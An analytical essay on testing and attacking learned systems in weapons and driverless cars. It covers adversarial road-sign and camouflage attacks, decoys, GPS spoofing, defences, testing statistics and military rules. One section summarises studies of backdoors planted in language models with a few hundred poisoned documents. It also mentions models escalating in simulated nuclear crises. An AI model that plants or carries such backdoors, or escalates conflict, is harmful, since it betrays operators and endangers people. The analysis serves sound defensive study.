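The usual measure of a learned system's error is its average loss in use:

E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

As before, x is an input, y is the right answer, and f(x) is the system's answer. L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E_Q is the average over Q, the inputs that happen to arrive.

An opponent does not leave the inputs to chance. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the opponent can turn x into, including x itself. For a picture of a tank, A(x) might contain every picture of the same tank with nets, paint or branches on it. The measure that matters for security is

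E_Q[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f(x′), y) ]

where "max" picks, for each scene, the version x′ that produces the largest loss. The right answer is still y, because a tank under a net is still a tank.

Suppose crews can arrange their nets in 100 ways, and for 600 out of 1,000 tanks exactly one arrangement fools the detector. If the crews arrange the nets at random, the detector misses six tanks on average, an error rate of 0.6%. If they know which arrangement works for each tank, it misses 600. A test with randomly arranged nets would give this detector an excellent score. The worst-case figure depends on A(x), so a supplier who calls a detector secure has to say what the opponent can do.

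When many systems run the same software, an opponent who finds a flaw in it can make them all fail at once. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, it loses one drone per mission on average, and it loses five or more in only about one mission in 300. The chance of losing all 100 is effectively zero. Now suppose the drones never fail by accident but all run the same software, and on any mission there is a 1% chance that the enemy has a trick that works against every drone. The army still loses one drone per mission on average, but each mission has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100.

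In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) makes this point about whole fleets of weapons. He argues that people make mistakes too, but different people in the same situation tend to make different ones, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to fail in exactly the same way. Soldiers with the same training are more likely to share mistakes than this suggests, as the Patriot crews showed. But an enemy can't practise on a copy of a crew, as it could on a captured weapon.

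That practice is more useful when the system behaves repeatably. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that a sophisticated opponent can engineer harmful inputs for any learned system that always gives the same output for the same input. The determinism that Cummings wants from weapons, which helps engineers trace faults, would therefore also help an enemy who has captured one.

An opponent can also exploit a system's predictable behaviour without deceiving it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10% in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with using such programs to manipulate the market, although researchers think several causes combined. Similarly, if an air-defence battery fires at every incoming drone, an enemy could send cheap drones until the battery runs out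 of interceptors, even though it classifies every drone correctly.

### Altered road signs

Researchers often target road signs, most famously a stop sign with stickers on it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes computer-designed sticker patterns meant to make a neural network read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. In photographs taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle, stickers resembling abstract art fooled the network every time, and stickers resembling graffiti did so in two-thirds of cases. In video filmed from a moving car, the art stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

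The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had built the network themselves and knew its weights. They cropped each image to the sign by hand, and they drove their car along a straight track at no more than 20 mph.

Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same images and videos through two standard detectors. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The original network was a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture that shows little else. A detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene, and the box it draws is never exact, so the pattern is slightly shifted and rescaled by the time the detector names the sign. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible. The sticker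 researchers later reported that an improved version of their method could fool detectors.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed to have consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found much less cause for concern when they tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used the three most promising published methods to design patterns against two publicly available detectors. Most outsiders would have to use a similarly indirect approach, because carmakers keep their software secret. The researchers then drove the cars towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs.

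Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 had no effect. The other two made the same car miss stop signs on all three runs, and one of them used a technique derived from the 2017 sticker method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Each combination therefore worked either every time or never. Three runs are too few to be sure of this, since an attack that fails three times in a row could still work more than half the time. But the pattern resembles the drone example. An attack that beats one car will probably beat others of the same model with the same software, but it will often fail against a different model. An army that ran several different recognition programs in its drones might gain some protection, but it would have to build and test each one.

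Wang and colleagues ran their tests at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The low speed gave the cars longer to detect each sign, which may have helped them. ARI still cites the sticker result as a reason to keep people in charge of weapons. The commercial tests support a narrower claim, that some systems on sale have a weakness an outsider can exploit reliably, and that nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

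### Vehicles and decoys seen from above

Researchers have also put printed patterns on and around parked cars to hide them from aerial detectors. This is harder from a greater height because the pattern fills fewer pixels. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 45 by 18 pixels, and a one-metre pattern on its roof fills 10 by 10. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same pattern fills about 3 by 3, too few for fine detail. But an army owns the vehicles it wants to hide and can cover them completely, which gives it more surface to work on than someone tampering with a road sign has.

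Simple methods may be enough to hide from software. The drone-maker Ihor Matviyuk says ordinary camouflage already defeats much automatic targeting in Ukraine, and some Marines reportedly used a cardboard box to evade a detection robot.

Decoys, by contrast, cause false detections. An inflatable missile launcher can look fake up close and still work, because it only has to resemble a real one in the few hundred pixels the detector receives. If an area holds ten real launchers and the enemy adds 40 decoys that the detector can't distinguish from them, 80% of its detections will be false, even if it had made no errors before.

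### Jammed and false signals

Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both can defeat a system that contains no neural network. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so, other things being equal, a transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver needs only a millionth of a satellite's power to match its signal. Crews can often detect jamming because the signal disappears, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, and the crew may have no reason to doubt it.

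The war in Ukraine offers some evidence about jamming. Kateryna Bondar estimates that drones there hit far more often when software steers them over the last stretch without a radio link. Jamming doesn't explain the whole difference, since hills and buildings also block radio links and pilots make mistakes. Using software to counter jamming also creates a new weakness, because the enemy can try to deceive the recognition software, and no pilot can correct the error once the link is gone.

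Spoofing can also mislead people who are far from any weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that false sensor data could cause a decision-support system to misidentify a target, and that planners might then accept the result because they think it came from several sources. They cite no military case of this happening.

### Corrupted training data

An opponent can also act years before a battle by planting examples in the data a system will learn from. Engineers call this data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which means the system behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

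*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested. The study trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models safer because they learn from more text.

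In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is very different from the hidden instruction to attack allied forces that Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

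In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker might get planted text into training data and how much of its effect would last. Using a simulated attack, they estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a web page would get it into the training data about 0.13% of the time, since most pages don't take comments and filters remove many of the rest. They also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the effect would keep shrinking in much bigger models.

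Neither study involved weapons. A missile detector learns mostly from pictures that an army or its contractors have collected, and a stranger can't alter those by posting comments on the web. But general-purpose models do learn from the web, and the Pentagon's Maven system contains one. The small size of detectors' training sets also gives them some protection. In a collection of 20,000 labelled images, 250 bad ones would make up more than 1%, so a careful check would have a good chance of finding some. An insider who labels the images would be a more serious threat.

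### What defences cost

In adversarial training, engineers try to reduce the worst-case error directly by generating altered inputs, ideally the most harmful ones in A(x), and teaching the network to answer those correctly too. Image classifiers trained this way usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images, partly because they learn to ignore fine details that are useful when an image hasn't been tampered with.

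Suppose that this training raises a detector's accuracy on attacked images from 5% to 50% but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 88%. If the opponent attacks a share a of the images, the hardened detector is better overall when

0.88(1 − a) + 0.50a > 0.95(1 − a) + 0.05a

which is true when a is more than about 13%. A carmaker whose cars hardly ever meet an altered sign would make them less safe by choosing the hardened detector. An army can't settle the question in peacetime, because the enemy will decide what a is.

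Another defence is to combine several types of sensor, since a printed pattern that fools a camera means nothing to a radar. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that each sensor misses 5% of targets and reports a false target in 1% of empty scenes, and that these errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting a target | Missed | False | To hide a target, fool | To fake a target, fool |
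|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors agree | 9.75% | 0.01% | either one | both |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 0.25% | 1.99% | both | either one |
| Two of three sensors agree | 0.7% | 0.03% | any two | any two |

With two sensors, either rule leaves the system open to one kind of attack and makes one kind of ordinary error more common. A third sensor helps with both problems, but it adds cost and weight, and sensors can interfere with one another, as Uber's and Volvo's radars could.

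Tracking objects over time has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if that took a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the car tries to detect it, but an attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If the car makes ten independent attempts, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time will hide it from all ten only 35% of the time, while a fake with a 10% chance of fooling the car each time will fool it at least once 65% of the time.

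Successive looks are not really independent, but the effect is still large in practice. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published hiding attacks, with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure, would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a car with this memory. This held even if the attacker knew the detector's weights. The memory is a good defence for a car that must not miss a stop sign, but in a weapon it would help an opponent who wanted to cause a false detection.

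People can easily catch some attacks. A driver can still read a stop sign with stickers on it, and ARI argues that humans have to stay involved because they recognise attacks that algorithms can't. But the operator has to see the object itself, not just a track on a radar screen. ARI also argues that human supervisors start approving decisions without checking them when time is short, and an opponent can choose to attack at such a moment. The opponent could also set off false alarms for weeks, until the crew stopped believing them.

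All these defences are hard to test. Engineers can try only the attacks they know, which are a small part of A(x), and a defence may do much worse against an attack they haven't tried. The two detectors that Lu and colleagues tested resisted patterns made for a different kind of network, but researchers then made patterns for detectors. Once an army uses a defence, its enemies can study it and design an attack to get round it.

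The defender has more of an advantage against poisoning because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Is this only camouflage?

A sceptic could reply that armies have always deceived their opponents. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to convince experienced German officers that the invasion would come near Calais. A detector that mistakes a decoy for a real target may still do better than a tired analyst looking at the same picture. The tests on commercial cars also support the sceptic, because most of the laboratory attacks failed even in good light, without rain, dirt or a fast approach to interfere with them.

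This is a good reason not to treat every laboratory trick as a weapon, but it is less reassuring about an enemy state. Wang and colleagues designed their patterns against public detectors without knowing whether they would work on the cars. An intelligence service with a captured drone could test its patterns on the real software as often as it liked and save the ones that worked for when they mattered most. Such patterns can also look harmless to people, so a crew watching the same video might not realise that anyone was deceiving the software.

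Once an army has discovered an opponent's trick, one successful software update can protect every drone, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. The trick may be hard to discover, though, because a drone it works on may not come back.

### Provoking a strike

An opponent may gain more by causing a false detection than by hiding, if the false detection leads an army to attack the wrong target. There appears to be no public record of anyone provoking a strike by deceiving an AI system, but several accidents suggest how it could happen.

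An enemy could cause a strike on civilians by making a clinic look like a command post, either to the sensors or in a targeting database, and then publish pictures of the aftermath. The outdated record of the school at Minab reportedly went through Maven as a military site, and a false record planted by an enemy could have passed through the same steps.

Scharre argues that opponents would also have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against the army using them. A soldier who received a radio order to attack his own base would probably ignore it, but a machine lacks the wider understanding to do so. In 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, though nobody died. The false threat seen by the Patriot had created a real one for the pilot, and an enemy who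 could cause that kind of mistake might get friendly forces to fire on each other without doing anything more.

A provoked strike could also draw in a third state. Puscas warns that systems with poor robustness can malfunction in ways that quickly lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship in 2026 nearly led American forces to board a vessel of another nuclear power. No public evidence suggests that an opponent planted the mistake, but a country that wanted to set the United States and China against each other would have reason to plant one. The software might also give bad advice about what to do next. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models tended towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short.

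On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Its satellites had actually detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right. But an opponent who wanted to cause a false alarm would try to make it match what the officer expected of a real attack.

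Scharre notes that the Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline but would have had little reason to trust the answer. The same problem would arise if an enemy deceived the software in a government's weapons and they killed another country's sailors. The government might truthfully explain what had happened, but a government that had attacked on purpose could give the same explanation.

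## How much testing would show that such a system is reliable?

A government would want to know how often its weapons err before it uses them in a war. Testing can measure this only within limits, which a short calculation shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is

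(1 − p)^n

If p is high, a clean record is unlikely. Testers usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a series of trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is about 1%.

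*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

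Waymo had covered about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but by running a taxi service rather than testing before release. The 275-million-mile figure also assumes no deaths. If one death occurs in n miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 4.7/n, which raises the required distance to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

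The public may also expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenth of Germany's road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. Showing that a car is 100 times better would require 27.5 billion miles of test driving.

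Under this rule, a weapon that must err less than once in 10,000 engagements needs 30,000 trials without an error. Combat will not provide that many, since Patriots had only about 11 engagements in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq. Trials for false detections can be much easier to run, because a battery can track friendly aircraft with its launchers switched off. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, which would have provided 30,000 such trials in about three weeks, though these would not have tested how often the system misses real missiles.

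A weapon that errs on average once in 10,000 engagements, the claimed rate, has only a 5% chance of completing the 30,000-engagement test without an error. To have a 90% chance, it must err only about once in 285,000 engagements, a rate nearly 30 times lower than the one claimed.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in use match those in the test, and that the software stays the same.

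Trials are not independent if they repeat the same conditions. Suppose that testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, they have 300 independent trials, not 30,000, and can claim only a failure rate below 1%. More generally, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between results in the same scenario. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 30,000 trials to about 2,750, which supports a claim of one error in about 900.

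Matching the conditions of use is just as demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must pick trials at random from the mix of situations the system will face, reproduce those situations accurately and judge every result correctly. An army doesn't know what mix its next war will bring. If 300 of the 30,000 trials involve jamming at night, they can support a failure-rate limit of only 1% for those conditions. If an enemy searches for the conditions the system handles worst and attacks only on jammed nights, the other 29,700 trials become nearly irrelevant.

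Updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests because the tested program is no longer the one in use. An update may not even correct the fault it targets, as Waymo's first school-bus fix shows. Retraining a neural network can also change its answers in unrelated situations, because the same weights contribute to many answers. If testers ignored results from earlier versions, they would have to start again after each update, and an army that updated its weapons monthly would need about 1,000 trials a day. Counting the earlier results in full would give them too much weight, but there is no simple formula for how much to discount them. Freezing the software would preserve the evidence, but an enemy could then keep exploiting any fault it found.

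These problems make the RAND figure a poor guide to how much testing is enough. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, considers the RAND paper dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. Replying to him on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) adds that the paper ignores similar aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier.

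### Simulators, test ranges and real use

Engineers can look for failures in several ways, and each has blind spots:

| Method | Failures it can reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous situations that engineers can describe | Effects missing from the simulator, such as an unusual reflection |
| Closed test range | Errors caused by real light, weather, radar echoes and equipment | Situations nobody thought to stage, and very rare failures |
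| Supervised trial use | Surprises in ordinary surroundings | Very rare failures, and what would have followed if nobody had stepped in |
| Incident reporting | Rare failures across a whole fleet | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

Cummings argues that armies must not rely on simulation alone, because developers of self-driving cars discovered the most common failures only after the cars were on real streets. She wants countries to build physical test ranges for AI, with private partners sharing the cost. She also wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to replace vague guidelines with specific test protocols. Participating countries would share data and lessons, as airlines did in the 1990s when automation caused new kinds of accident. Since many weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight, she thinks people should use their judgement before a system is deployed,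 by certifying it.

Her evidence strongly supports testing in the physical world, but it is weaker support for using closed ranges. The surprises she describes happened on public streets, where nobody had planned the scene. Tests on a range with a low sun and long shadows might reproduce false detections, but staff could stage a pedestrian being thrown from one car into the path of another only if they had thought of it first. Armies may also refuse to share results that reveal a weapon's weaknesses. Sharing test protocols is more realistic, because two countries can run the same test without exchanging results.

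The case for simulation is strongest in rare situations, which most ordinary trials never include. Suppose that once in 1,000 sorties, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descends towards an air-defence battery. Testers would need about three million ordinary sorties to show that this leads to a wrongful launch less than once in a million sorties. A simulator can start every run with the broken transponder. There, 3,000 runs without a wrongful launch would show that the failure rate in that situation is below 0.1%, and because the situation arises only once in 1,000 sorties, that means less than one wrongful launch per million. Engineers can also repeat the runs after every update, without endangering anyone or revealing the weapon's behaviour to foreign satellites.

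This calculation needs a good estimate of how often the situation arises and a simulator that reproduces what matters about it. It also doesn't cover situations missing from the list. Physical tests can help check the simulator's accuracy. If engineers run a few hundred scenes both on a range and in simulation and get different results, thousands more simulated runs would be misleading. The Defense Science Board (2016) urged the Pentagon to develop new methods for both testing and simulation. A sensible programme would run most of its tests in simulation, use physical tests to check the simulator, and then keep monitoring the system in use.

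Incident reports can make a fleet safer, though they come too late for the first victims. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating meanwhile. This requires operators to report the faults and investigators to find their causes.

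### Safety cases and road standards

Airliners meet a much stricter standard than cars, about one critical failure per billion flight hours, but nobody tests them long enough to prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that observing this rate directly would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers instead gain most of their confidence by examining how the aircraft works, and use tests to support that analysis.

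A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It begins with a main claim, such as that a missile battery will not fire at friendly aircraft more than once in 100,000 sorties. Smaller claims support it, for example that the battery predicts each object's position correctly, and each needs evidence. The argument must also state its assumptions. A safety case for the Patriot in 1991 might have said that its tracking was accurate provided crews restarted the system every few hours. Stating that assumption would have given the Army a reason to ask how long its batteries were running, though it would not have corrected the system's clock error.

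Engineers can monitor some of these smaller claims during use to catch problems early. If a safety case includes the claim that a car normally stays at least a metre from pedestrians, they can count how often it comes closer. A rising count is a warning even if the car has hit nobody. Engineers call such measures safety performance indicators.

Two road standards build on these ideas. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component is broken but the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it. The Cruise crash fits this description. Under the standard, engineers identify dangerous scenarios and reduce the number that remain unknown. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product and includes extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. It does not set a number of test miles after which a car counts as safe.

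Good evidence about a design also lets each test justify more confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can use n failure-free hours to justify confidence in about another 10n. Without such prior knowledge, n failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another n. A manufacturer could therefore start with a small fleet, observe it for a year and then expand. But most of the confidence comes from the original 95%, which engineers reach by understanding the design in detail. Nobody can yet understand a large neural network that well, so armies can't use this method for the systems where they would most like to.

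A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have diluted terms such as "safety case" while avoiding firm limits on acceptable risk. They want military AI to meet established risk thresholds set by democratic institutions rather than developers. Their criticism is mainly about general-purpose models, but it applies to any weapon, because a supplier that chooses the main claim in its own safety case can choose one that is easy to support.

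### Guarding a learned system with a simple one

Since engineers can't fully analyse a large neural network, Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on it less by adding a guard, a simpler program that checks the network's decisions while the system runs and overrides any that break a safety rule. Engineers can verify the guard by conventional methods, so the whole system can obey the safety rule even if the network is unreliable.

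The clearest example is an uncrewed aircraft that must stay within a set area. The network may fly it in any way inside the boundary. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave the area. Neither system has to recognise anything in a camera image.

The same method could limit a weapon to a certain area, time and number of shots. These limits are useful, although a false satellite signal could mislead the navigation system. They can't stop the weapon from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the area, because a guard against that mistake has to identify the vehicle. To do that, the guard needs its own perception, usually another learned system with the same problems. If it instead uses the first system's picture of the scene, it will miss any object that the first system missed.

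Cars can partly avoid this problem with a simple guard that brakes for any large object ahead without identifying it, as Volvo's automatic braking might have done in Tempe. But the guard may brake too often, and it doesn't cover other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that needed 37 categories to describe 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. They propose using layers of protection, as nuclear power stations do. A second learned system, built differently from the first, would handle most dangerous situations smoothly, and the simple guard would brake only if both failed.

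The second system helps less if the two tend to fail together. If each fails one time in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 100 million. But nobody can practically verify that the failures are independent, and some scenes are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the second system to make emergency stops rarer, not to prove that the car is safe. An air-defence battery gains less from this design because it has no safe default like braking.

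### What military rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or request operator input. A simple guard could enforce much of this last requirement.

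The directive also requires developers to check, after the first operational tests, that changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". They must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. The directive requires tests to confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed rapidly. Rapid reprogramming makes sense when an enemy finds a weakness, but each quick change leaves less time to collect evidence about the new version.

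The directive assigns a senior Pentagon official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't state any, so outsiders can't tell what "sufficient confidence" meant for a particular weapon.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles from incoming objects, so a new system like the Patriot could avoid this review. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for other weapons. The waiver clause leaves the separate duty to test in place, but the three officials would no longer check the results before use.

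British rules rely more on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to provide one, and the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds duties specific to AI. British safety practice generally asks engineers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so there isn't one failure rate that every weapon must meet.

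### Fewer testers and faster updates

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the results are good enough. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He presented this as a way to remove duplication. The Army, Navy and Air Force still conduct their own tests, so the cut mainly reduced independent scrutiny of those tests. Cummings sees the wider loss of AI testing staff as a reason for other countries and NATO to take the lead.

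In June 2026, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The 90 days his memorandum allowed for updating Directive 3000.09 have passed, but no new version appears to be public.

New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* says they connect operational evaluation to the automated process that builds and delivers updates. This could help with outdated evidence, because engineers could run thousands of old scenarios on every new version. These tests would not find failures in situations that the scenarios don't cover. The rules also require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

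In November, Hegseth issued guidance intended to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The 2023 directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend a base against drones from the senior review, so ordinary testing is the main safeguard against a false detection.

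## Does the evidence from the road carry over to weapons, and what limits follow?

Cummings bases her case for stricter testing of weapons on the record of self-driving cars, so much depends on how alike the two are. Her 2026 argument has four premises:

1. Weapons will use the same techniques as self-driving cars, especially neural networks that recognise objects in images.
2. The cars' main failures appeared only once they were driving among the public.
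3. War is less familiar and more uncertain than traffic.
4. Weapons move too fast for people to supervise them.

She concludes that countries that want such weapons must test them far more thoroughly, and that people must certify them before use. She implies the premise about war but doesn't defend it. She writes that neural networks struggle when a scene doesn't match their training, and that the cars' weaknesses are "amplified in military contexts".

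### Shared techniques, different jobs

Weapons and cars still share few AI techniques, because by Cummings's own account most AI in today's weapons is rule-based. The evidence from the road therefore applies mainly to newer weapons, such as the Ukrainian drones that use machine-learning software to steer themselves to a target.

Even for those drones, the evidence about perception carries over better than the evidence about planning. Finding a lorry in a drone's video is much the same task as finding one in a car's, and either detector can fail when the light or the landscape changes. Waymo's cars, by contrast, passed stopped school buses partly because their planning software tried to avoid blocking the road, a problem no interceptor has. Nobody knows how often the cars misperceived a scene, though, because many of the rear-end crashes that Cummings attributes to possible false detections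 may have had other causes.

Weapons can also share the cars' main weakness without sharing their software. The Patriot had no neural network, yet it failed when crews ran it for days, and again when many friendly aircraft were flying nearby. This supports Cummings's conclusion but makes the evidence from cars less important to it, since the Patriot's own record is already a good reason for strict testing.

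The premise that failures appear only in real use is less true of weapons than of cars. Tests and exercises had revealed some of the Patriot's faults before the 2003 shootdowns. More tests would not have saved the Tornado's crew unless someone also had the authority to keep the battery out of service until engineers fixed the fault. This is a reason to favour certification, which gives someone that authority.

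Cummings faces a difficulty here, though. If the worst failures appear only in real use, a certificate issued beforehand can't cover them, however good the test range. A certificate should therefore be provisional and require that the first deployment be small and that failures be reported.

### Is war harder than traffic?

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, offers some support for the premise about war. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Maven's image recognition initially had training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States tried to use Maven to monitor refugees, found it would not be useful, and had to collect satellite images of Ukraine to retrain it. An army may learn where it will fight only a few weeks ahead, whereas a robotaxi company can map a new city for months before carrying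 passengers there.

But "war" covers very different jobs. A ballistic missile follows a path that physics largely determines, through a sky with far fewer objects than a city street. Patriots stopped nearly all the missiles they engaged in 2003. The premise is doubtful for a narrow task like missile interception, and much more convincing for a drone searching a town for armed men. But a narrow task can become harder when conditions change, as the Patriot crews found.

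The road record looks too optimistic as a guide to weapons, because weapons face an opponent. An enemy will look for the next fault after one is corrected, which pedestrians do not do when Waymo corrects a fault in its cars. Cummings complains that competition stops car companies from sharing best practice, but they must at least report their crashes. Armies do not have to report their failures, so one army may repeat another's mistake.

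### Where speed matters

Cummings is right that nobody can properly supervise an interceptor in its last seconds, but many other weapons leave more time. The school at Minab had been in a database under an outdated label for years, and staff had time to check it before the war. ARI quotes Paul Scharre's view that for many applications a person could still authorise each target with little delay, because homing missiles already fly themselves after launch.

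Supervision of planned strikes tends to fail for other reasons, such as too many targets, too few staff or a shared error in the data, so the remedy should differ too. With an interceptor, people have to make most of their judgements before the battle, when they certify the system and decide where to switch it on. For a planned strike, certification would be a poor substitute for looking at a recent photograph of the target, which may take minutes and prevent a massacre.

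### What failure costs, and what waiting costs

An air-defence battery has no safe fallback comparable to a driverless car pulling over, which makes its errors more dangerous. But an attack drone that loses track of its target can often fly home or crash in an empty field. The lack of a safe fallback is therefore a problem mainly for defensive systems, which also have to react fastest.

Shared faults are also harder to correct in war. Waymo could update its whole fleet, but an army may be unable to update drones that are already beyond radio contact.

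Drones also carry no passengers, so an army may consider a result excellent even if four drones in ten fail to find a target. Nobody would ride in a car that failed four trips in ten. A standard copied from cars would therefore be too strict about a drone's missed detections. It might be too lenient about false detections, because a car that falsely detects an obstacle brakes, while a drone that falsely detects a tank attacks whatever is there.

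People make terrible mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Waymo's cars make elementary errors, yet they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Examples of strange machine errors therefore can't show that an AI weapon is worse than a soldier. To show that, an army would have to compare the number of wrongful attacks with and without the machine under similar conditions, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

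Defenders of military judgement can point to armies' real but uneven incentive to make weapons reliable, since a faulty one may kill their own troops. The Pentagon had good reason to repair the Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment, yet it still hadn't properly done so by 2003. The incentive is even weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, who can't vote or easily sue.

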